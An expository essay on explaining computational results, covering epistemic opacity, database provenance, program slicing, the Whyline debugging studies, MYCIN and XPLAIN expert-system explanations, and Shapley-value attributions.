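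The Collatz process, which takes 27 to 1, has shortcuts. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next step is always a halving. Combining these two steps into one shortens the path from 27 to 1 from 111 steps to 70. A number of the form 4*m* + 1 reaches 3*m* + 1 in three steps, so 41 can go straight to 31. Longer lists of such rules allow longer jumps, but nobody has found a formula that gives the step count of 111 directly, or proved that none exists.

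Mathematicians have not even proved that every starting number reaches 1. Evans (2026), in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, quotes Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." But mathematicians can still prove results about many runs at once. In September 2026 Lech Mazur published a theorem on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics. According to the theorem, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed share of starting numbers *n* reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(*n*) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 26, 27 and 28 that formula gives between 34 and 35 steps, which is more than enough for 26 and 28 but far too few for 27. So there may be a short explanation of what many runs have in common, even if nobody can predict an individual run without carrying it out.

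### Too many steps to take in

A finished derivation can be more than anyone can grasp. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

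Reading the proof's code at ten seconds per line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. Mathematicians can inspect any step, and they know the hypothesis is true, but as Romero remarks, they do not know why. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof.

*Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (Greif) quotes a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element that matters for knowledge of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Rule A was opaque to the claimant until the office sent it, and the path from 27 is opaque to anyone who has not worked it out, but neither is essentially opaque. The Lean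 proof may well be essentially opaque to a reader with a human memory and lifespan. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues, however, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people involved.

Beisbart finds Humphreys's definition unclear because a computation can be divided into elements in several ways. A scientist may well know every element if each is large, such as the state of a simulated climate at one date. But if each element is a single addition, they are probably not all relevant. Two other philosophers, Durán and Formanek, tried to avoid this problem by calling a process opaque if nobody can check all the steps of its justification. Their idea goes back to a debate over the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations.

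Beisbart thinks that both definitions are also too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant calculation in a simulation. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and rose above 1 at the next, without seeing that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. Someone who has written out all 111 steps from 27 is in a similar position, because they cannot tell from those steps how long the path from 29 will be.

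Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding, for him, includes being able to reason from a changed set-up to a changed outcome and back again. Experimenters test roughly the same ability when they give people explanations. Once the claimant has Rule A, she can reason in both directions, finding her award for new earnings and working out that an award of 200 would require earnings of 800.

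Beisbart's contrasting example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Climate scientists know the model's starting state and equations, and they can test whether the program solves them properly. But they cannot easily infer what rise the model would predict if it treated clouds differently, or what change would lower the figure to 0.32 metres. Running the model again helps, as Beisbart accepts, but it is slow. On one processor, a low-resolution version needed about four hours to simulate a month, so the whole period would take about 220 days.

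Beisbart's definition suits scientific work better than benefit letters, because it concerns what average scientists find difficult. A claimant who cannot work with percentages might still fail to understand a rule that any scientist could follow. Humphreys's definition at least refers to a particular person.

### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person might have of a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm the whole program carries out, meaning the procedure in outline and not just the function it computes. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run transparency* is knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

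Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that the examination might take longer than a lifetime, and that the examiner might still not know how the steps combine to produce the result. Humphreys also wrote about irreducible processes in which many parts act at once and the interaction, in a phrase he took from Marr, "is its own simplest description". As with Rule 30, someone would have to prove that a particular system has no simpler description.

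An engineer who can calculate how a neural network will classify a picture may still not know how the network as a whole distinguishes one sort of picture from another, or how much each node contributed. Creel calls this a lack of functional transparency. Burrell attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. Climate models can also lack functional transparency, because over the years programmers add patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory, and these patches may change the algorithm.

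Poor structural transparency can hide errors in widely used code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Even someone who understands both the algorithm and the code may not know what went wrong in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data. Creel also discusses the scores courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These often rely on the number of prior arrests, so if police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that bias. A defendant could confirm that his number of arrests is correct and read the whole program without finding a mistake.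 To discover the bias, he would have to know how the police came to make the arrests.

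## Tools that trace a program's output to its data and code

A figure may pass through several databases before it reaches a user, and anyone who doubts it needs to know where it came from. Some software records where a result came from while computing it, and other tools find the lines of code that produced it. Either can save a person from reading every step of a run.

### Which records an answer came from

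Suppose the benefits office pays a grant after a flood and holds three records:

- *p*: Ana lives in Mill Lane.
- *q*: Mill Lane flooded.
- *r*: Ana is on a caseworker's emergency list.

A database query lists everyone whose street flooded, plus everyone on the emergency list. Ana appears in the result. Records *p* and *q* together are enough to put her there, and so is record *r* alone.

*Provenance* is a record of which input data an output came from and how the program combined them. The simplest kind, *lineage*, is the set of all the records that contributed. For Ana's appearance in the result, that set is {*p*, *q*, *r*}. *Why-provenance* lists separate sets of records that are each enough to produce the answer, here {{*p*, *q*}, {*r*}}. It therefore shows that Ana would stay in the result if somebody deleted *r*, which lineage does not show. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance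 in Databases*, call each set in the why-provenance a witness.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced *how-provenance*, a formula that multiplies the labels of records the query uses together and adds the terms for alternative ways of reaching the result. Ana's formula is *pq* + *r*. The office can use it to check whether she would stay in the result if the caseworker took her off the emergency list. Setting *r* to 0 and the other labels to 1 gives 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, so she would stay. Deleting the record labelled *q* as well would give 0, and she would drop out. With all three labels at 1, the formula gives 2, the number of ways the query finds her.

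Anyone who has the how-provenance can work out the why-provenance, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, one query might list every entry in the office's address table, and another might list every entry whose street appears somewhere in that table. Every entry matches itself, so the two queries always give the same list, though by different procedures. If Ana is the only person in the table who lives in Mill Lane, her entry has the why-provenance {{*p*}} under both queries. Its how-provenance is *p* under the first query but *p*² under the second, which uses her record twice, once as the entry to list and once as the match.

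Why-provenance depends partly on procedure. If Ana has a neighbour in the table, with record *n*, the matching query also finds her entry by pairing it with the neighbour's, and her why-provenance becomes {{*p*}, {*p*, *n*}}. Cheney and colleagues prove that the minimal witnesses, which contain no smaller witness, are the same for all equivalent queries, so they depend only on the function.

Neither kind of provenance includes the purpose of the query. The formula *pq* + *r* doesn't show why the office pays grants to people in flooded streets, or why caseworkers may add names. A formula can also leave out the query's conditions. Under Green and colleagues' definition, a condition multiplies a record's label by 1 if the record meets it and by 0 if not. So if the office limited the grant to people who earn under 1,000, and Ana qualified, her formula would still be *pq* + *r*.

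How-provenance also omits arithmetic, because its labels stand for records and not for what a query does with the numbers in them. If a query calculated the award of 140 from an earnings record *e* and a rent record *h*, the how-provenance would be *eh* under both Rule A and Rule C. Under Rule B, which does not use rent, it would be *e*. The claimant could rule out Rule B but still could not predict next month's award.

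Provenance is more useful to someone who suspects that a fact is wrong. *Where-provenance* identifies the cell from which a query copied a value. In ProvSQL, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database, a user can hover over a value in the result to highlight its source cells, according to the documentation page *where provenance*.

### Too much data or too little

Many systems find the input data behind a result by tracing backwards. Each operation records which inputs produced each of its outputs, and the system follows these records from the result to the original data. *Explaining Outputs in Modern Data Analytics* (Chothia, Liagouris and colleagues, 2016) shows that this method can return far too much data, and can also return too little to reproduce the result.

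Their example of a trace that collects too much comes from a program that finds which members of a network are connected, directly or through others. Each member starts with a different number. In each round, every member takes the smallest number among its own and its neighbours', until all connected members share one number. If A has the smallest number and B is A's neighbour, B gets A's number in the first round, and the link between them fully explains B's number. But the program recomputes B's number from all of B's neighbours in every round, so a naive trace collects those neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually everyone connected to B.

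Chothia and colleagues cut this down in two ways. First, they ignore data that arrived after B first received the number. Second, where an operation keeps only the smallest of several values, they trace that value and drop the others. They tested the method on data from the social networks LiveJournal and Twitter, the larger with almost 1.5 billion links. When they used only the first way, some explanations still contained as many as a million links. Adding the second reduced explanations to between three and five links.

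Tracing returns too little in a program that counts the words unique to each document. Document 1 is "the quick brown fox" and document 2 is "the lazy dog". The count for document 1 is 3, because "the" appears in both. Tracing back from the 3 leads to "quick", "brown" and "fox", which all come from document 1. But if someone runs the program on document 1 alone, the count is 4, because "the" is now unique. The remedy is to repeat the trace:

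1. Trace the result backwards and collect the input data, here document 1.
2. Run the program again on those data alone.
3. Look for intermediate records that did not exist in the original run and that affect the result. Here "the" has appeared among the unique words of document 1.
4. Trace each of these back through the original run to find out what had kept it out. That leads to "the" in document 2, so document 2 joins the collected data.
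5. Repeat from step 2 until no such records appear.

The process must end, because the collection only grows and can never exceed the original input. Chothia and colleagues also tried it on stable matching, the problem of pairing people so that no two of them would both prefer each other to their current partners. Explaining some pairings took as many as a hundred rounds of tracing, and keeping the notes needed for tracing made the matching take more than four times as long. For two large collections of medical terms, keeping notes added between 29% and 44% to the running time. Chothia and colleagues do not know whether simpler explanations of the pairings exist.

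The two documents are enough for a computer to get 3 again, but a person given the documents and the number still has to guess that the program counts unique words. Chothia and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a witness explains why an answer exists but "does not provide any information about the process" behind it.

A similar test works for language models, even though nobody can usefully follow notes from one of their operations to the next. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 case files. A model might read a 35-page file and name the officer involved, and a journalist then has to check the name. The researchers' software removes parts of the file and asks the model the question again. If the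 answer stays the same, those parts stay out. The sentences left at the end reproduce the answer, and removing any one of them changes it.

Asking the model for its sources worked less well. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which sentences its answers came from, the sentences it named reproduced the answer only 74% of the time.

Lin and colleagues warn that sentences sufficient for the model may not be sufficient for a person. They also give an example in which the method succeeds without explaining the answer. For a question about the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the software could return only the 3 from that list, since the average of 3 alone is also 3. The 3 reproduces the answer by coincidence, much as Rule C reproduced the award of 140.

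### Explanations built from parts

Most provenance systems were designed for tables of records, but programs also process text, lists and web pages. Hallé and Tremblay, in *A Generic Explainability Framework for Function Circuits*, treat a program as a set of basic functions connected like components in a circuit. Each basic function has a rule that links parts of its output to parts of its input. Chaining these rules gives an explanation for the whole program.

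One of their programs reads a file of eight lines containing the numbers 2, 7, 18, 2, −80, 7, 1 and 10. It checks whether every three successive numbers average above 3, and returns "false". Each average depends on all three of its numbers, and one failing average is enough to make the result false. Lines 3 to 5, lines 4 to 6 and lines 5 to 7 therefore each explain the result on their own. Line 5, which contains −80, is in all three explanations, and changing it to 10 would bring every average above 3. A plain list of the lines involved, 3 to 7, would not single out line 5.

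Someone has to write the rule for each basic function, and a poor rule gives a poor explanation. The method also does not explain the functions themselves. It shows that an average came from three particular numbers, but not what an average is.

When a program chooses the best of several options, tracing the data behind that option does not explain why the program rejected the others. Suppose a route planner recommends a bus journey of 55 minutes over a train journey of 60. The bus journey consists of 40 minutes of travel, 12 of waiting and 3 of walking, while the train journey consists of 30, 25 and 5. Martin Erwig and Prashant Kumar have developed a method for such cases, in which programs keep each total broken down into its parts and then look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the bus takes 10 minutes longer to travel but saves 13 minutes of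 waiting. That saving is enough to explain the choice, so the explanation can omit the 2 minutes saved on walking.

This is closer to what a traveller wants to know than a list of roads and timetables would be. It still relies on the planner's designers' choice to count a minute of waiting the same as a minute of travel.

### Slicing a program

Provenance leaves out the program's instructions, but *program slicing* identifies the parts of a program that can affect a chosen value. Together, these parts are called a slice. Mark Weiser introduced the idea in 1979. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) reports that Weiser believed slices match the mental abstractions programmers form when debugging.

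The following program applies Rule A and also calculates the rent-to-earnings ratio for the office's statistics. The last three columns show which lines belong to a slice for the award.

| Line | Instruction | Any input | Earnings 900 | Earnings 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read earnings and rent | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | deduction = 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | if earnings > 300, do line 4 | yes | yes | no |
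| 4 | deduction = 0.6 × (earnings − 300) | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | ratio = rent ÷ earnings | no | no | no |
| 6 | award = rent − deduction | yes | yes | yes |

To find a slice, a tool starts at line 6 and works backwards through two kinds of dependence. Line 6 has a *data dependence* on line 4 because it uses the deduction that line 4 sets. Line 4 has a *control dependence* on line 3 because line 3 determines whether line 4 runs. A *static slice* covers all possible inputs, so it includes both line 2 and line 4, either of which may set the deduction. It leaves out line 5 because the ratio doesn't affect the award.

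A *dynamic slice* follows only the dependences that occur in one run. When earnings are 900, line 4 overwrites the 0 from line 2, so the slice leaves out line 2. When earnings are 200, line 4 doesn't run and the deduction stays 0, so the tool traces back from line 6 to lines 1 and 2 and never reaches line 3.

Unlike provenance, a slice shows the claimant the 300 and the 0.6, along with the instructions that use them. If she can read code, she can use the static slice to work out her award for any earnings and rent. The dynamic slice for earnings of 900 is shorter, but it omits line 2, so it does not show the deduction for someone who earns under 300.

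Weiser argued that no method can always find the smallest possible static slice, so practical tools give even expert readers some irrelevant lines. In a neural network, most outputs depend on most of the weights, so a slice would leave out very little.

Conventional slicing tools also work only for particular programming languages. *SLICEMATE* (2025) avoids this by having language-model agents produce static slices without first building a graph of the dependences. However, a model can get the dependences wrong. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives one example in which a model added two incorrect lines to a three-line slice, and another in which it invented a statement. A programmer who relies on such a slice could misunderstand the program, so someone has to check the slice against the code.

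Language models now use slices too. *CausalRepair* (2026) describes a system for repairing faulty programs that slices both the failed test and the program's code, then gives a language model only the code that bears on the failure. Counting successful repairs can show whether a slice helps the model, but it gives little evidence of whether the slice would help a person.

### Asking why and why not

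A claimant with earnings of 200 might ask why the office deducted nothing. The reason is that the condition in line 3 was false, but the dynamic slice omits that line. Programmers, too, often ask why something didn't happen. *Designing the Whyline* reviews Ko and Myers's earlier studies of people programming in Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds, and reports that 68% of the questions were of this kind.

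The Whyline tool lets a programmer choose "why did" and "why didn't" questions from a menu of things that happened or could have happened on screen. It keeps a history of the run. For a "why did" question, it finds the instruction that produced the output and displays part of the dynamic slice behind it. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the instruction that would have produced the missing output, then the condition that kept that instruction from running. Sometimes it finds that the event did happen but had no visible effect, or that nothing in the program could have caused it.

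One participant, whom Ko and Myers call Ellen, was making a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac-Man to shrink when a ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size. When she asked why, the Whyline displayed the false condition that had blocked the change and the earlier event that had made it false. Pac-Man had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. The program was working as she had written it, and without the tool she might have searched for an error that did not exist.

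Ko and Myers published the first user study in 2004. Five people used Alice with the Whyline, and four had used it without the Whyline in an earlier study. All were students on a master's course in human-computer interaction, and each had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six features. Six identical debugging problems came up in both studies. The time from noticing the failure to finding the error totalled 934 seconds without the Whyline and 120 seconds with it, a factor of 7.8. People with the tool completed an average of 3.20 features, compared with 2.25 for those without it.

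The factor of nearly eight comes from only six problems, which the researchers selected afterwards because they matched. They did not assign people to the two groups at random, and they improved the tool between sessions. The first session's version could not answer "why didn't" questions, and the participant called it useless. The study is good evidence that the idea was worth developing, but a weak basis for predicting how much time it would save other programmers.

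A later version of the Whyline worked with Java, a language that professional programmers use. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers tested it in 2009 with 20 master's students in software engineering, who had a median of 1.5 years' experience in industry. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which lets a programmer pause the program at chosen lines and step through it. Every student had 30 minutes to work on each of two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design application.

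| Task | Succeeded with Whyline | Succeeded with debugger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that did nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Whyline group about twice as fast |
| Find out why a list left out a class with a duplicate name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No difference |

Ko and Myers report that people with the tool succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast, but this describes the checkbox task. On the harder task, most people in both groups ran out of time. The design was much stronger than in the 2004 study because both groups worked on the same tasks with the same interface. But the groups were small, nobody knew the ArgoUML code beforehand, and neither group could edit the program, which programmers normally do to test their guesses. All the participants could read Java, so the results do not show whether a similar tool would help the claimant.

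The Java Whyline was better at leading people to the faulty code than at helping them see what was wrong with it. People who found the cause of the missing list entry still needed considerable time to understand it. Ko and Myers think this is because the tool has information about what caused the output but not about what the program is supposed to do. A Whyline for the benefits program could lead the claimant from 140 back to the 0.6 on line 4, but it could not show her why the number is 0.6. Builders of expert systems, which explained their conclusions by listing the rules they had applied, had run into the same problem by the early 1980s.

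## Expert systems that explained and justified their conclusions

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists. A Stanford University team developed one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s. It advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Doctors are responsible for the treatment they give, so the team wanted them to be able to see how MYCIN had reached its recommendations.

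### Replaying the rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the if-then rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. If it could not yet confirm a condition, it made that a new goal and tried more rules or asked the doctor. It stored the goals in a tree, along with the rules it had tried and why any had failed.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands that used this tree. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see which goal the information served and which rule connected the two. HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion down to whatever had established it.

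In an example MYCIN consultation, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It also displays Rule 037, with the conditions it has already confirmed listed first.

| Part of the reply | What it is |
|---|---|
| The organism is gram-negative (a laboratory stain result) | Fact about this case |
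| It is rod-shaped | Fact about this case |
| It can grow with or without oxygen | Fact about this case, which MYCIN inferred |
| The patient did not catch it in hospital | Condition still open, hence the question |
| If all four hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli* | Rule |

The doctor types WHY again and learns that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. Typing HOW about the oxygen brings up Rule 027, which gave 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it. These numbers are *certainty factors*, which the rule writers used to express how strong the evidence was. Typing HOW about the stain produces "You said so" and a reference to question 11.

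This doctor has much more information than the claimant with her letter, because MYCIN's replies include the rules as well as the facts. MYCIN could also answer some "why not" questions. For example, it could explain that it had ruled out streptococcus because the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was a rod.

However, HOW led only to more rules and to answers the doctor had typed in. No command gave the reason for a rule, so the doctor could not find out why an infection from outside hospital points to the Enterobacteriaceae. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the WHY command grew out of a debugging aid that Edward Shortliffe had added, which printed the current rule in program code. The team translated the rules into English for doctors, and Randall Davis then extended WHY and added HOW. This history makes the lack of reasons less surprising, because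 someone who is debugging a program mainly needs to know which rule it is using. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces of this kind help with debugging but have limited value for most users.

### Reasons the rules did not record

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon came across a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason.

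The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. In a 1983 article, which he later edited as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he explained that the rules recorded neither the reasons for them nor the strategy behind their order.

Rule 543, for example, treats a patient's steroid use as evidence that *E. coli* is causing their bacterial meningitis, with a certainty factor of 0.4. The rule makes medical sense because steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information. According to Clancey, certainty factors generally combine how strongly the evidence points to a cause with how important it is to consider that cause when choosing treatment, so a reader can't tell from the rule how much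 each contributed to the 0.4.

The rules also did not record the reasons for the order of their conditions. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers whether the patient is an alcoholic, so that the doctor is not asked this about a small child. MYCIN treated the age check like any other condition. The order of the whole diagnosis also followed a plan, from the general to the specific. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This plan was implicit in the rules, and MYCIN could not state it.

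Sometimes the order of MYCIN's questions had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A doctor who wondered why one question came before another could not tell from MYCIN's replay of its rules whether the order reflected a sound medical strategy or an accident of data entry.

Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which they describe in *NEOMYCIN* as keeping the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical knowledge. Untangling the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them.

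### A program that kept its reasons

At MIT, William Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. When the program requested a patient's calcium level, a doctor could ask why. The program displayed the answer that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. Its traces were more detailed but mixed medical steps with record-keeping. For a patient with a severe thyroid deficiency, the trace showed that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list of reasons, but not why such a patient should have less digitalis.

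Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. Programmers use their reasons when they write a program, but the program runs perfectly well without them. His solution, XPLAIN, was to have another program write the digitalis advisor and keep a record of how it had done so. He supplied it with two bodies of knowledge:

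- The *domain model* contains facts about causes. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all increase the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
- The *domain principles* contain methods. One of them covers any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as a drug. If the patient has that finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.

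The program-writer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so it writes a check for each. It continues until every goal has become a basic operation such as addition, and it stores the whole derivation.

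When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why?". The first sentence of the reply gives the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity. The next two, drawn from the domain model, explain that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity. The last sentence gives the resulting step, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. When the advisor then asks about calcium, its explanation is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

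The reply about potassium contains no facts about the patient, whose potassium level the doctor has not yet entered. Its first and last sentences describe the process, and the two in between give the rationale. That rationale is also the real reason the step exists, because the program-writer added the check by matching the principle to those causes. If a programmer had typed in the explanation separately, it could have become false as soon as somebody changed the code.

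The reply justifies reducing the dose, but not the size of the reduction. The old advisor used a factor of 0.75 for high calcium, and nothing about automaticity explains why it should not be 0.8. XPLAIN also can't explain why low potassium increases automaticity, because its domain model includes that fact without a reason for it. Every rationale has to stop somewhere, and Clancey observed that a full justification of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds, whereas most people are satisfied once they hear about the effect on teeth.

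Keeping facts and methods apart also made the methods easier to reuse. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that most of the principles he wrote for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model.

### Traces, strategies and deep explanations

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had built enough of these systems that *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) could sort their explanations into three categories. Southwick illustrated the categories with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a car's engine failure.

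| Category | Explanation of the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | You reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule links this to the filter |
| Strategic | Of the three engine subsystems, the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed to it |
| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails |

A strategic explanation describes the plan behind the steps in a trace and may include a reason for their order. NEOMYCIN could give such explanations. In Southwick's example, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has recently been in hospital, and the program replies that it is looking into her medical history to get a fuller picture. Hasling points out in *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System* that a strategy stated as a general principle is useful for teaching because it also applies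 to other cases.

A deep explanation gives the rationale for a rule, which can include steps the program never took. MYCIN went directly from "under 8" to "no tetracycline", while the deep explanation connects the two through the drug's effects on bones and teeth. Even a perfect trace of MYCIN's run would not contain those intermediate steps. Doctors may skip them too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they normally went through.

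### Why a complete trace can leave out the reason

Suppose the parent of a six-year-old asks why the child cannot have tetracycline. A complete trace would show that the child is six, that the rule excludes children under eight, and that MYCIN therefore did not prescribe the drug. The parent can then predict what the rule will do for any child. But the rule and the trace would be the same whether tetracycline killed young children, did not work on them, or stained their teeth.

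The difference matters when a child is dangerously ill. If tetracycline killed young children, no doctor should ever give it to them. But the danger is to their teeth, so Clancey argues that a doctor may have to break the rule when the infection could be fatal. A rule can fit several rationales, just as the claimant's award of 140 fitted three rules. Even complete knowledge of the inputs and the process does not determine which rationale is right. The rationale is therefore a third component, in addition to the input facts and the process. Here it includes a value judgement as well as a fact about the drug, because the rule makes sense only if black teeth are worth avoiding.

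The child's age and the rule together entail that MYCIN will not prescribe tetracycline, which is all that Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation requires. They are also what produced the output on that occasion. One might therefore object that a rationale justifies the process but does not explain the result.

But people who ask "why?" often want to know whether the process is reasonable. In the spring of 1979, Swartout recorded the questions that medical students and fellows asked while using the old digitalis advisor. One of them read its recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout answered that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The planned surgery is an input fact, but its effect on sensitivity is a rationale, which the advisor could not have supplied. Other users asked how the advisor had calculated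 a figure, or what "stable" kidney function meant. Swartout did no formal analysis, so the recordings show that people ask for rationales but not how often. Consumers also ask for rationales, such as why a criterion counts towards a credit score.

MYCIN always treated WHY as a request for the rule and goal behind its question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its developers later found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending partly on what the user already knew. This ambiguity is a good reason to find out what the user means, but not to leave out the rationale.

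Rationales are harder to check than traces. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation, though it still helps people remember the rule. By 1993 Clancey no longer regarded justifications as objective proof that a rule was correct. He called them design rationales, which help people improve a system over time, and warned that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule.

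### Demonstrations and tests

Most of the evidence from this period comes from demonstrations. The tetracycline rule does not mention teeth, and XPLAIN's sample dialogue shows that a program can give the medical reason for a step, but neither shows that doctors understood the advice better or chose safer doses. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey in which 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a medical advice program, but this does not show that explanations helped them. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* criticizes people for having taken the need for explanations for granted ever since MYCIN, without a theoretical basis.

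Researchers ran some controlled tests in the 1990s. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, gave 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system, with traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most. But the study measured acceptance, and a convincing justification could also lead an auditor to accept a bad conclusion.

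*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (Everett, 1994) tested 260 students on a simulated system that matched products to manufacturing processes. Traces of the system's reasoning helped the students duplicate it, and justifications led them to endorse it. Whether the system gave justifications also affected how easy the students thought it was to use, although justifications had no bearing on its ease of use.

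## Explaining a learned model's output by its inputs

MYCIN could display the rule behind a question because a person had written it. A neural network has no such rules, so researchers often ask how much each input contributed to the output instead of trying to interpret the network's weights. An *attribution* is a score for that contribution. In a credit decision, income might score +40 and a missed payment −25. In a photograph, every pixel gets a score.

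*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes two popular methods. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP tries different combinations of the inputs and divides the result among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

### Half and half

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for a *baseline*, a reference input such as an average applicant or an all-black image.

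Suppose a model has two inputs. Let *f*₀ be its output when both are at the baseline, *f*₁ its output when only the first has its actual value, *f*₂ when only the second does, and *f*₁₂ when both do. The Shapley attributions are

φ₁ = ½(*f*₁ − *f*₀) + ½(*f*₁₂ − *f*₂)

φ₂ = ½(*f*₂ − *f*₀) + ½(*f*₁₂ − *f*₁).

In the first line, the first bracket is the effect of adding input 1 before input 2, and the second is the effect of adding it after. The formula averages the two. The values φ₁ and φ₂ add up to the whole difference, *f*₁₂ − *f*₀.

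Suppose a bank's software has one input for each of two managers, which is 1 if that manager approves a payment and 0 if not. The output is the share of the payment released. Both managers approve, and the bank releases the full payment. The software might require both approvals (AND), accept either (OR), or release half the money for each (the average).

| Function | Neither approves | Only one approves | Both approve | Attribution to each manager |
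|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ |
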